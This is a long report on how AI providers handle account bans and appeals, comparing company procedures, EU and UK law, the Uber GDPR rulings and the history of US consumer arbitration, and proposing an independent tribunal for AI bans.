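1. a reviewer who did not make the first decision
2. the reasons for the ban
3. a chance to add facts and documents
4. a deadline for the decision
5. an answer that deals with what they wrote
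6. a reviewer with the power to restore the account

Most of these safeguards do little on their own. A new reviewer who sees only the original file will often agree with the original decision, and a user who doesn't know the reasons for that decision can't tell which new facts would matter.

When a provider agrees to restore an account, it also has to follow through. In another forum thread, *Account Deactivated* (2026), a subscriber wrote that OpenAI had closed their account on 9 July, then told them this was an error and that it would restore their access. Two days later, OpenAI wrote that it was upholding its decision to issue a "warning" and would consider no more appeals. The account was still closed, and the subscriber had lost access to more than 30 custom GPTs they had built.

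### What the main providers offer

The table compares the published procedures of three providers. The Google column covers suspended cloud projects, including those that use Gemini through the API.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reviewer | A person, according to its report for 2024, but not necessarily a new one | The Safeguards team, but not necessarily a new person | Not promised |
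| Reasons | It "may" give them | Not promised | A notice may mention only a "policy violation" |
| New facts | Yes | Yes, through a form | Yes, but one user reported a 500-character limit |
| Deadline | An aim of 10 business days for UK users | None | None, and some appeals take three weeks |
| Answer to the user's arguments | Not promised | Not promised | Not promised |
| Power to restore | Yes | Yes | Yes |

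OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* states that the company aims to review reports, appeals and complaints within 10 business days, though complex cases may take longer, and that it will follow up only if it needs more information or has more to share. A UK user who hears nothing for a month might therefore not know whether OpenAI has rejected the appeal or not yet read it. Elsewhere, OpenAI says only that it "may reassess" a decision, though it promises to reverse the enforcement action if the appeal succeeds.

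Google's delays in handling appeals can ruin a small business. ErikaB (2026), a Google community manager, wrote in *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process* that customers sometimes wait up to three weeks. If a suspended project costs its owner $500 a day, a three-week wait costs $10,500. ErikaB advised against sending a second appeal because it can reset the customer's place in the queue.

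An appeal to Google must explain what caused the problem, how the customer fixed it and whether they acted intentionally. A developer who accidentally published an API key and then replaced it can explain this, but somebody who did nothing wrong and doesn't know what Google thinks they did can't describe the cause or the fix. ErikaB encouraged customers to send complete appeals by warning that incomplete ones "often require manual review", which suggests that software handles at least some complete appeals without a person.

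Two customers described worse experiences on Google's developer forum, though nobody has verified their claims. *Requesting Help* describes an appeal that was limited to 500 characters, or about 80 words, and was still unanswered after 11 days. *Gemini Access Blocked for “Policy Violation”* reports that Google promised a response within two business days but had sent none after two weeks.

Smaller providers may publish less about appeals. Mistral AI's *How does Mistral comply with the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)?* explains how users of the French company's chatbot can contact support and report content, but doesn't describe a way to appeal.

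### Rejections within minutes

On 7 November 2026, ChatGPT users began reporting a wave of sudden account closures. Sina's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) reports that the closures mainly affected accounts that were registered in bulk, bought in countries with lower prices, or paid for with shared cards. Many other users said they had followed the rules and that OpenAI had wrongly linked them to banned accounts. iFeng's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026) describes a subscriber who denied ever having a second account and whose appeal failed in about an hour.

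Some rejections were apparently much faster. *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026), an article on VPNLab.io, quotes a customer of about four years who said OpenAI rejected their first appeal within minutes and a second, more detailed one in about a minute. The customer concluded that nobody could have read the second appeal.

These reports are unverified, and a quick rejection isn't always wrong, since payment records can settle some fraud cases almost immediately. But most people read around 250 words a minute, so a reviewer would need about two minutes to read a 500-word appeal, and longer to check it, yet this one was reportedly rejected in one minute. OpenAI's report for 2024 said a human agent reviews appeals against account closures. Either OpenAI no longer does this for every appeal, or the customer is mistaken about the timing, or a person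 dismissed the appeal without reading it properly. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by telling each user whether a person read their appeal and what that person checked.

### Publicity as an informal appeal

Some users get their accounts back after complaining in public. In April 2026, Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw and had since joined OpenAI, posted on X that Anthropic had suspended his Claude account. According to Tinycore Studios' *Anthropic Banned OpenClaw's Creator From Claude. Then Reinstate Him* (2026), the post went viral and Anthropic restored the account within a few hours. An Anthropic engineer offered to help and told him the company had never banned anyone for using OpenClaw.

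The Argentine firm Belo, the television researcher log4j and the Google customer Noah also got their accounts back after posting publicly. The timing doesn't prove that publicity was the reason, since an ordinary appeal may have been about to succeed. But publicity probably made a difference, because it alerts engineers and executives who never see the appeal queue. rvarella also believed that publicity helped, and complained of not having thousands of followers "to make noise as other people have done".

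Publicity is a poor way to choose which cases to review. It favours people with large audiences, who are no more likely to be innocent than other users. It also requires users to repeat the accusation in public. Someone wrongly accused of hacking may be willing to do that, but few people want search results to link their name to child exploitation.

If a provider reverses a ban after a viral post, it should find out why the ordinary appeal failed or was still pending, then look for other users with the same problem. For example, if a new rule wrongly flagged Steinberger's unusual traffic, other developers with similar traffic probably lost their accounts too, and restoring only his would leave them locked out.

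### When AI hears the appeals

Meta shows what can go wrong when software decides both bans and appeals. In March 2026, the company said it would give AI more power to judge which Facebook and Instagram accounts break its rules and to handle appeals, as Constantin reported. Months later it laid off thousands of staff, including some who had done that work. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

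SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) draws on Canadian news reports about Jasmine Ault, who lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile in September. Within minutes of her appeal, Meta told her that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again. The only reason it gave was that her account "doesn't follow our rules", and she could reach only chatbots.

Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts. If they posted the material, a second classifier check could have correctly found that it broke the rules, but Rodney would still have been wrongly blamed. Only information from outside the account could have cleared her. She sent identity documents and complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, but nothing worked until *The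 New York Times* intervened.

Meta says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says its older tools banned all five accounts that the *Times* asked about, so those cases are not evidence against the new ones. AI may well make better first decisions, but users still need an independent appeal.

Suppose human staff would wrongly ban 100 people, the AI would wrongly ban 87, and everyone wrongly banned would appeal. The same AI, reviewing the same evidence again, might correct 5% of its own mistakes, while a person who hears from the user might correct half.

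| First decision | Appeal | People still wrongly banned |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Same AI | 83 |
| People | New person | 50 |
| AI | New person | 44 |

Whether the appeal adds something new matters much more here than the first decision. A different AI model that could read the user's documents and question the user might also do well, so the reviewer does not always have to be human. But providers would have to test such a model on cases the first system got wrong, because its average accuracy across all cases would be a poor measure of how well it handles those.

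### What Article 20 of the DSA requires

EU law gives some users a right to an appeal. Under Article 20 of the DSA, users can challenge a decision to restrict their content, payments, service or account. In a chapter on the law, Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, explains the main requirements:

- The appeal is free, and users have six months to make it.
- The system must be easy to use and allow them to support their complaint properly.
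- If the decision was wrong or the measure too severe, the platform must reverse it without undue delay.
- The platform must give a reasoned decision and tell users where else they can seek redress.

He also infers that a platform must keep disputed content until the time for an appeal has passed, because otherwise it could not reverse its decision. If he is right, a platform is not allowed to delete a banned user's work after two weeks, which one OpenAI user said happened to them.

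Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the rule on automation, which requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely" by automated means. An article on Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this wording lets staff supervise the system without examining every complaint. Husovec expects at least a proper response to the user's objections. The two readings are compatible if software drafts the response and staff check enough of its work to know that it is reliable, which they could not learn from totals alone.

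Platforms that do not comply risk fines of up to 6% of their global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

### Which AI services the right covers

Articles 20 and 21, which provide for internal appeals and outside review, bind online platforms, a different legal category from search engines. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, so that designation does not extend Article 20's protection to every ChatGPT user in the EU.

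According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, the designation also requires OpenAI to comply by January 2027 with rules on assessing and reducing systemic risks, annual independent audits and giving data to regulators. An audit might reveal that OpenAI handles complaints badly, but it would not reopen individual cases.

#### From private chats to published GPTs

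An online platform stores material for its users and, at their request, disseminates it to the public. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* gives the definition of dissemination, which is making information available to "a potentially unlimited number of third parties". The law excludes services for which this is only a minor, ancillary feature. Applied to the features of AI services, the definition gives roughly these results:

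| Feature | Reaches the public? | Right to appeal under Article 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Private chat | No | Probably not |
| Programming interface | Not by itself | Probably not |
| Web search | Yes, but shows other people's websites | Not as a search engine |
| Chat shared by a link | Possibly | Arguable |
| Custom GPT in a public store | Yes | Strong case |
| Public feed or forum | Yes | Strong case |

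Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hybrid. They consider it a hosting service because it stores users' prompts, and think custom GPTs give it some characteristics of a platform. If ChatGPT is a hosting service but a private chat is not part of a platform, OpenAI would have to send a statement of reasons after banning a user for what they wrote in a chat, but would not have to consider the user's reply.

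The subscriber with more than 30 custom GPTs could probably appeal under Article 20 if OpenAI removed one of them from its public store. If OpenAI closed the whole account over a private chat, any published GPTs would disappear too, and the subscriber could argue that this restricts their use of the platform as much as removing each GPT would. OpenAI could answer that its decision concerned only the private chat.

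The Commission's past practice slightly favours OpenAI's side. It designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. But they also note that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and doesn't seem to have separated its functions, and they regard the status of the chat function as open. Most users banned over private chats therefore can't count on Article 20, while people who publish through the service have a reasonable case that it covers them.

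The companies' documents don't make clear which decisions users can appeal. In its report for 2025, OpenAI says that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, but doesn't specify which ones. Google's *European Union Digital Services Act Resolution Options* covers only those of its services that count as platforms, and mentions internal appeals "if that option is available to you".

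Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires every online platform that isn't a small or micro business to offer users an appeal. Anthropic calculated that in the six months to October 2025 it was well below the threshold of 45 million monthly EU users, which exempts it from the additional duties of the largest services. But if Claude's public features make it an online platform, Anthropic still owes users of those features an appeal.

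### Automated decisions and the Uber drivers

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, may help users whom the DSA leaves out, because it doesn't depend on whether anything was public. Article 22 restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, among other exceptions. It must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, which comes close to a right of appeal.

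In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these rules to several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case, the drivers lost significant income and asked Uber for information about the decisions. Uber replied that people had reviewed the decisions. The court found that these reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. WageIndicator says that in a linked case, the court also upheld an appeal by drivers for the ride-hailing company Ola, who had asked about the "fraud probability score" it had given them.

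According to the EU agency Eurofound, Uber could not rely on trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reported that when Uber failed to comply, a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day.

The ruling on symbolic review matters most for AI bans. A provider can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the classifier recommends. If reviewers spend ten seconds on each case and almost never reject its recommendation, a court could reasonably treat the decision as automated. The ruling on trade secrets also weakens the argument that providers must keep all their reasons confidential, although a court might accept more secrecy about a classifier that detects biological weapons misuse than about one that detects taxi fraud.

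A banned AI user would still have to show a significant effect, which would be easier for a freelancer who had lost a contract than for a casual user. The GDPR protects individuals rather than companies, so a firm in Belo's position could not use Article 22 for itself. The drivers were seeking information, which can help prove a ban was wrong but doesn't restore an account.

### Business users, the UK and the US

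A separate EU regulation, the platform-to-business regulation of 2019, requires all but small online platforms to run a free complaint system for businesses that reach consumers through them. Issuu's *EU P2B Complaints* is a typical example, in which the digital publishing company offers a form and promises to handle complaints "within a reasonable time frame". A company that sells a service through an AI provider's public store might qualify, but one that only buys API access to build its own product probably would not, because the provider isn't connecting it with consumers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, partly because it overlaps with newer laws, so businesses can't count on it for a long-term right to appeal.

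In the UK, the Online Safety Act requires certain services to accept complaints, including about content that automated detection has wrongly restricted. OpenAI accordingly lets UK users complain if it has used "proactive technology" in a way that breaks its own terms. But the Act mainly covers search services and services on which users can encounter one another's content, so it is unclear whether it covers private chats with a model. The same is true of EU law. Users also can't demand a decision if OpenAI misses its 10-day target.

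US users have no general statutory right to appeal. Apart from California's uncertain right to fair procedure, they depend on the contract and on consumer law. The contract rarely helps because providers write it, and a provider that says it "may" reassess a ban has made almost no commitment to do so.

Consumer law could help customers if a provider broke a clear promise. If a provider said that a person reviews every appeal but let software reject them, the FTC or a state attorney general could argue that this was deceptive, and some states let customers who lost money sue. The customer would need evidence that only the provider has of how it handled the appeal, and might have to take the claim to private arbitration. Such laws also give providers a reason to promise less. For example, OpenAI might reduce its legal risk by no longer saying that people review appeals, even if they do.

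### Whether fraudsters would swamp the system

Most features of a real appeal take time. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 would have taken 99,500 hours, or about 100 people working full time for those six months. A company of Anthropic's size can afford that, but the number of appeals could rise sharply if fraud rings used AI to appeal every ban.

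The best reply is to match the appeal to what is at stake. For illustration, a provider could divide the same 398,000 appeals like this:

| Stake | Example | Appeals | Time each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | New account in a batch of near-identical ones | 300,000 | 2 minutes | 10,000 |
| Medium | Individual with years of saved work | 90,000 | 15 minutes | 22,500 |
| High | Whole organisation, or an accusation of child exploitation | 8,000 | 2 hours | 16,000 |

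This would take 48,500 hours, about half as many as before, and would give the most serious cases eight times as much attention. Deadlines could differ too, since a company whose product has stopped working may need an answer within a day, whereas the owner of a week-old account can wait two weeks. The provider should judge the stakes by the accusation and what the user would lose, not by the price of the subscription. Otherwise, a free user accused of child exploitation would get less attention than a paying user accused of sharing a password.

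The provider might put an innocent person in the lowest group because of the same mistake that led to the ban. If the users who complained in November were telling the truth, OpenAI had wrongly linked them to banned accounts, and a quick check that relied on the same link would have repeated the mistake. Users should therefore be able to move to a higher group by providing evidence that is hard to fake on a large scale, such as a verified identity or a long payment history in their own name.

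When thousands of appeals look alike, software can group them and a person can read a random sample. If a group contains 10,000 appeals and none of the 200 sampled is credible, the provider can be 95% confident that fewer than about 150 come from innocent people. It could then reject the group, but with a message explaining how to get an individual review, because 150 wrongful bans would still be a lot.

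Providers can also act against people who abuse appeals. The DSA lets platforms suspend the complaints of users who frequently make manifestly unfounded ones, and OpenAI warns that misusing its complaints process may lead to action. Providers should use this power carefully, because someone who appeals five times may be an innocent user whom nobody has answered.

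## What the history of private arbitration shows

A user who loses an internal appeal may want an outsider to decide. In the US, the contract may send the dispute to *arbitration*, in which a private person, often a lawyer or retired judge, hears both sides and makes a binding decision. Banks, phone companies and employers have used arbitration clauses for decades, so there is plenty of evidence about how arbitration works when one side writes the rules.

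A case usually begins when someone files a claim with an arbitration company, or *forum*, and pays a fee. The forum bills the other side, helps appoint an arbitrator and sets a timetable. The parties exchange fewer documents than they would in court, and the hearing is private. A court can enforce the arbitrator's decision but will almost never reconsider it. It can overturn the decision if the arbitrator was corrupt or clearly biased, for example, but not for an ordinary mistake about the facts or the law.

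### How arbitration reached consumers

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements except on grounds, such as fraud, that would invalidate any contract. At first, businesses used it mainly in disputes with each other. In *Southland Corp. v. Keating* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Act also binds state courts, which made it much harder for states to protect consumers from arbitration clauses.

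*AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) removed another protection. Vincent and Liza Concepcion complained that AT&T had advertised free phones and then charged them $30.22 in sales tax. Their contract required arbitration and contained a *class action waiver*, a promise not to join with other customers in one case. California's courts refused to enforce such waivers when a company had allegedly cheated many people out of small sums. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 overrides this rule.

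AT&T's clause was unusually generous. The company paid the costs of any claim that wasn't frivolous, and owed at least $7,500 if an arbitrator awarded a customer more than the company's last offer. But in his dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer asked what rational lawyer would take a $30.22 claim. A 2015 study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, suggests that few consumers arbitrate small claims. In the six financial markets it examined, the leading arbitration forum received only about 25 cases a year in which consumers claimed $1,000 or less. The regulator issued a rule in 2017 to stop financial companies from blocking class actions, but Congress repealed it within months.

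### What AI providers' terms say

Among five large AI companies, only OpenAI makes arbitration the normal route for disputes with US consumers. Anthropic's terms, Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) and Meta's *Terms of Service* send disputes to court. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which cover the Grok chatbot, also send disputes to court, but they require arbitration if a court refuses to enforce the choice of court. SpaceXSI was formerly called xAI.

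| Company | Where a consumer's dispute goes | Opt-out from arbitration | Class actions | Damages limited to the greater of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | National Arbitration and Mediation (NAM), or a small claims court | Within 30 days of opening the account | Barred | $100 or 12 months' payments |
| Anthropic | Courts in San Francisco | Not needed | Not barred | $100 or 6 months' payments |
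| Google | Courts in Santa Clara County, California | Not needed | Not barred | $200 or 12 months' payments |
| Meta (general terms) | Courts | Not needed | Not barred | $100 or 12 months' payments |
| SpaceXSI | Courts in two Texas counties, with the American Arbitration Association (AAA) as a fallback | None | Barred | $100 or the amount paid |

Meta's rules vary by product. US developers who use its models through the API must arbitrate disputes, according to ConductAtlas, and so must Meta headset users unless they opt out. Meta AI has supplementary terms that override the general ones where they conflict.

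Access to a court may be worth little to a banned user. Under Anthropic's terms, a subscriber in Maine who pays $20 a month would have to sue in San Francisco for at most $120. SpaceXSI's fallback, arbitration, could be worse. Each side normally bears its own costs, and neither may reveal that the case exists. The arbitrator also cannot grant an injunction, so one who found that SpaceXSI had banned an innocent person could still be unable to order it to restore the account.

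Arbitrators and judges also apply the contract, which the company wrote. OpenAI needs only to "determine" that it has grounds to close an account, so a user might have to prove that OpenAI did more than make an honest mistake. In its terms, Google promises to give advance notice when reasonably possible, describe its reason and let the user clarify the issue, with exceptions that include cases where this would cause harm or compromise an investigation. A user may find it easier to prove that Google skipped these steps than that it misjudged a conversation.

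### The National Arbitration Forum

The worst known failure of consumer arbitration involved the National Arbitration Forum, a Minnesota company that arbitrated credit card debt cases. It advertised itself to businesses as a way to avoid "the costs and risks of the jury system". *The Arbitration Trap* (O'Donnell, 2007), a report by the consumer group Public Citizen, analysed nearly 34,000 of the Forum's California cases from January 2003 to March 2007. The data existed only because California required arbitration companies to publish some of their results, which no other state did, according to ABA Journal.

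Consumers started 118 of the cases. An arbitrator took part in about 19,300, of which businesses won 94% and consumers won 4%. The Forum had more than 1,600 arbitrators nationwide, but 28 of them handled nearly nine in ten of the California cases.

| Arbitrators | Share of cases | Decided for the business |
|---|---|---|
| The busiest 28 | Nearly 90% | 95% |
| 120 others | Slightly over 10% | 86% |

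One arbitrator signed 68 decisions in a single day and awarded the companies all of the nearly $1 million they had asked for. If he did all the work in one eight-hour day, he spent about seven minutes on each case. Another arbitrator, a Harvard law professor, awarded a consumer $48,000 in a dispute with a credit card company. The company then had her removed from its other pending cases, and she resigned, complaining of "apparent systematic bias".

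O'Donnell also describes people who repeatedly told the Forum that an identity thief had run up the debt, but the Forum ignored them. They were in much the same position as the developer jungwuk, who said that a stranger's message had arrived under their ChatGPT login. In both situations, the records can be accurate and still identify the wrong person.

The 94% figure is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because almost all the cases were debt claims, and most people sued for a credit card debt probably owe the money. Many never reply, and they would lose in court too. Christopher Drahozal and Samantha Zyontz, who study arbitration, later found that creditors did no better in AAA arbitrations than in court. We also can't learn much from the Forum's results about how consumers fare when they bring the claim. The removal of the Harvard professor is more troubling than the win rate, because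 it suggests that a company could punish an arbitrator for ruling against it.

Minnesota sued the National Arbitration Forum on 14 July 2009 under its laws on consumer fraud, deceptive trade practices and false advertising, according to the Federalist Society's *National Arbitration Forum Settlement with Minnesota Attorney General* (2009). The state alleged that the Forum posed as neutral while a hedge fund linked it to Axiant, a large debt collector, according to ABA Journal's *An AG's Quick Victory*. Law firms connected with the collection business had allegedly filed nearly 60% of the Forum's debt cases. The attorney general, Lori Swanson, said the field had been "tilted against the consumer toward the company", as quoted in *State gets arbitrator to halt its work*.

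The Forum denied the allegations but settled within a week and left consumer arbitration on 24 July. It kept handling internet domain name disputes, according to Ballard Spahr's *NAF Agrees To Exit Consumer Arbitration Business* (2009). Because the case settled, no court decided whether the state's claims were true.

Many contracts still named the Forum as the only place to resolve a dispute. Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether another arbitrator could take its place. The Fifth Circuit refused to enforce one such clause in *Ranzy v. Tijerina* (2010), whereas the Third Circuit allowed a replacement arbitrator in *Khan v. Dell* (2012). A contract that sends AI users to a single tribunal should therefore name a substitute.

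#### How a forum comes to depend on one side

In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2012), lawyers who had litigated against mandatory arbitration called the relationship between debt collectors and the Forum "symbiotic". A forum can come to depend on a company even if it takes no bribes and never tells anyone how to decide. The company writes the clause that names the forum, and the forum earns a fee from each case. A consumer will probably never return, but the company may bring thousands more cases or take them elsewhere. André points out in *The Use of Arbitration in the Credit Card Industry* that arbitrators have a similar reason to please the company, because they want it to hire them again.

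Even if every arbitrator is honest, a forum can bias the results by choosing who hears each case. Suppose a forum has ten strict arbitrators, who find for consumers in 5% of cases, and ten lenient ones, who do so in 20%. If the forum divides cases equally between the two groups, consumers win 12.5% of them. If it sends 90% of cases to the strict group, consumers win only 6.5%, even though each arbitrator decides cases the same way as before.

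### Whether frequent users of arbitration win more often

Alexander Colvin (2011), in *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration*, examined 3,945 employment cases that the American Arbitration Association closed between 2003 and 2007, all under procedures the employer had written. Arbitrators decided 1,213 of them, and employees won 21.4% of those. Employees won 31.6% of cases against employers that appeared once in the data, but only 16.9% against those that appeared repeatedly. When the same arbitrator had more than one case with the same employer, the employee win rate was 12%.

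Colvin and Mark Gough later used more cases to study what happens as an employer appears repeatedly before the same arbitrator. *The Arbitration Epidemic* (2015), by Katherine Stone and Colvin, gives the employee win rate as 17.9% the first time an employer appeared before an arbitrator and 4.5% after 25 cases with the same arbitrator.

Consumer cases show a similar pattern. David Horton and Andrea Chandrasekher's *After the Revolution* (2015) studied 4,839 consumer cases filed with the AAA between 2009 and 2013, and found that the companies that arbitrated most often won more and paid less. Their *Arbitration Nation* (2019) expanded the work to 40,775 consumer, employment and medical cases at four forums. Law firms that appeared often also did well, while people without a lawyer rarely won. So some of the advantage probably comes from experience, which either side can get by hiring a firm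 that arbitrates often.

#### The defenders' case

Defenders of arbitration say it gives ordinary people a hearing they could not otherwise afford. In Colvin's data, an arbitrated case took about a year on average, much less time than litigation, and employers paid all the fees beyond a small filing charge in 97% of the cases that reached a decision. *An Empirical Study of AAA Consumer Arbitrations* (Drahozal and Zyontz, 2010) examined 301 cases that ended in 2007. Consumers who brought claims won something in 53% of them, and the average award to those who won was about $19,000. The average case took about seven months.

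The success of frequent users also has an innocent explanation, since experienced companies settle the cases they expect to lose. Suppose two employers each face 40 strong claims and 60 weak ones, and an unbiased arbitrator finds for the employee in 80% of strong cases and 5% of weak ones. The first employer settles nothing, so employees win 35 of 100 decisions. The second settles 30 of the strong claims, so employees win 11 of the remaining 70, or 16%. This gap is about as large as the one Colvin found, even though the arbitrator is unbiased.

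Settlement explains less well why employees do worse when their employer meets the same arbitrator again, because an employer's skill at settling does not depend on who the arbitrator is. But the employers who return to the same arbitrator most often may also be the best at settling, so this evidence suggests favouritism without proving it.

Securities disputes provide a better test, because a computer draws up a random list of arbitrators and each side then strikes out or ranks names. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied about 9,000 such cases in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2018). Some arbitrators consistently awarded investors more than other arbitrators did, and those who favoured the industry were 40% more likely to be selected. Firms knew the arbitrators' records and most customers did not, so a process that gave both sides the same choices still favoured the firms.

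### When thousands of people file at once

Companies that banned class actions also agreed to pay most of the fees for each individual case. Around 2018, plaintiffs' lawyers began to use this promise against them by filing thousands of individual claims at once, a tactic known as *mass arbitration*.

In *Abernathy v. DoorDash* (2020), DoorDash couriers claimed that the company had wrongly classified them as contractors. They filed thousands of claims with the American Arbitration Association and paid a $300 fee each. DoorDash owed $1,900 per case and refused to pay. Judge William Alsup ordered it to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, which implied about $9.5 million in fees before any claim was heard. He wrote that "this hypocrisy will not be blessed", noting that DoorDash had insisted on individual arbitration and now wanted something like a class action.

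The tactic can pressure even a huge company. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after lawyers filed more than 75,000 claims, mostly about recordings made by its Alexa devices. But the pressure has little to do with whether the claims are valid, because a company that faces $1,900 in fees over a $200 dispute saves money by paying the $200, even if the claimant is lying.

Most companies rewrote their clauses instead of dropping them. Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation, moved their customers' disputes to a new forum, New Era ADR. Under its rules, arbitrators would decide a few test cases and apply the results to everyone else with the same complaint. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), a federal appeal court refused to enforce these terms. The court found that customers in the later cases could be bound by a test case they had not known about and had no chance to influence,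 and that the rules gave them no proper way to obtain documents from the company.

Other courts have been more favorable to companies. In *Wallrich v. Samsung* (2024), another federal appeals court overturned an order requiring Samsung to pay about $4 million in fees for some 35,000 claims. Under a 2019 California law, a company can lose its right to arbitrate if it doesn't pay its fees within 30 days. The state's Supreme Court upheld the law in *Hohenshelt v. Superior Court* (2025), but interpreted it so that a company doesn't necessarily lose that right if its late payment was innocent.

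OpenAI's 2026 terms contain a milder version of these defences. If the same or similar lawyers file at least 25 similar claims within 90 days, NAM groups them into batches of up to 50, with one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees for each batch. If 5,000 banned users filed claims and the company's fee was $2,000 a case, OpenAI would pay $10 million in fees for individual cases and $200,000 for 100 batches. The clause avoids the worst feature of Live Nation's system because it doesn't bind one batch to another's result, but 100 arbitrators could therefore reach different conclusions about the same faulty classifier.

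### The domain name system

A more successful private tribunal has handled disputes over internet addresses since 1999. Anyone who registers a domain name ending in .com, for example, agrees to the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP). A trademark owner can complain that somebody has taken a name in bad faith, perhaps to sell it back at a high price. The complainant must prove three things:

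1. The domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark.
2. The holder has no legitimate interest in the name.
3. The holder registered and used it in bad faith.

The procedure is quick and almost entirely in writing. The holder has 20 days to reply, and the panel normally decides within 14 days of its appointment. At the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the largest forum, a complaint about one to five names costs $1,500 with one panellist and $4,000 with three. The complainant pays, but the two sides share the cost if the holder asks for three panellists. The panel can only cancel the name, transfer it or reject the complaint. A holder who loses can put the transfer on hold by going to court within ten business days.

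Much of this process would suit disputes over bans by AI providers. Panels decide narrow questions, the fee is known in advance, and a court can still correct a bad decision. Panels also publish their decisions with reasons, so lawyers can learn how they interpret "bad faith" and critics can count how often each side wins.

Those published decisions soon revealed a problem. The complainant chooses the forum, which gives forums a reason to attract complainants. Michael Geist (2001), in *Fair.com?*, analysed more than 3,000 early cases:

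| Forum | Complainants' win rate |
|---|---|
| National Arbitration Forum | 82.9% |
| WIPO | 82.2% |
| eResolution | 63.4% |

Complainants took most of their cases to the first two. eResolution, a Canadian company, went out of business in 2001. Geist also found that complainants won about 83% of cases decided by a single panellist, whom the forum appoints, but 60% of cases decided by three, whom both parties help choose. At the National Arbitration Forum, six people decided more than half of the single-panellist cases, and complainants won 94% of those.

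Some of this difference could have an innocent explanation. A domain holder who pays for a three-member panel probably has a serious defence, while many of the others never reply. But in both its domain name and credit card work, the same company concentrated its cases among a few people, who ruled overwhelmingly for the side that had chosen the forum. A forum that gained from pleasing complainants would have good reason to assign cases this way, whether or not it did so deliberately.

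### What it costs to contest a $20 subscription

Suppose OpenAI wrongly bans someone who has paid $20 a month for a year. The contract limits damages to $240. If the user has a 40% chance of winning the full amount, the claim is worth $96 before costs. The table assumes that the user values their time at $25 an hour, that a lawyer charges $300, and that individual arbitration has a $50 filing fee. It omits filing fees for the joined cases, where they would be small per person.

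| Route | Work required | Cost per user | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small claims court in California | $30 fee and 5 hours of the user's time | $155 | −$59 |
| Arbitration without a lawyer | 10 hours of the user's time | $300 | −$204 |
| Arbitration with a lawyer | 10 hours of a lawyer's time and 2 of the user's | $3,100 | −$3,004 |
| 5,000 users in 100 batches | 1,400 hours of lawyers' time in total and 1 hour of each user's | $109 | −$13 |
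| 5,000 users in a single case | 400 hours of lawyers' time in total and 1 hour of each user's | $49 | +$47 |

Only the single case is worth bringing, and OpenAI's terms prohibit it. With these figures, batching makes a claim much cheaper for each user, but still not quite worth bringing.

If getting the account back, along with years of saved work, is worth $2,000 to the user, a 40% chance of success is worth $896, and arbitration without a lawyer becomes a reasonable choice. It's still too slow to help a freelancer much if they need the tool this week, because OpenAI requires the user to spend up to 60 days trying to settle first, and an order may not come until the next year. By the end of those 60 days, the company may have deleted the chats that would prove the user right.

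Users with serious losses are also badly served. The log4j account held about $500 in credit, and a developer could lose a $5,000 contract, but the terms exclude lost profits and cap all other damages. A company that knows it will never owe a wrongly penalized $20 subscriber more than $240 has little financial reason to spend $300 on avoiding the mistake.

### Lessons for a tribunal on AI bans

An outside tribunal would have to be funded differently from most arbitration. Users can't be expected to pay the real cost of a decision about a $20 subscription, so the AI companies would have to pay most of it. But if they paid, say, $100 for each case, a fraud ring with 500 closed accounts could threaten to run up $50,000 in fees. An annual levy based on each company's number of users would remove that threat. The tribunal could charge users a deposit of perhaps $20, return it unless the claim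 was dishonest, and waive it for people who can't afford it.

A fixed budget also creates a risk, because the tribunal would save effort by rejecting cases quickly. Independent reviewers should therefore decide a random sample of its cases again, and providers could have their own bans checked the same way.

Neither side should choose who decides. Dispute resolution providers have an incentive to favor whoever chooses them, which was the company at the National Arbitration Forum and is the complainant in the domain name system. The EU's dispute settlement bodies, which users choose, face a version of this problem. Random assignment from a fixed list would be better, with objections allowed only for a specific conflict of interest. Even the right to strike out a few names would help AI companies more than users, because a company that appears in hundreds of cases will know every adjudicator's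 record.

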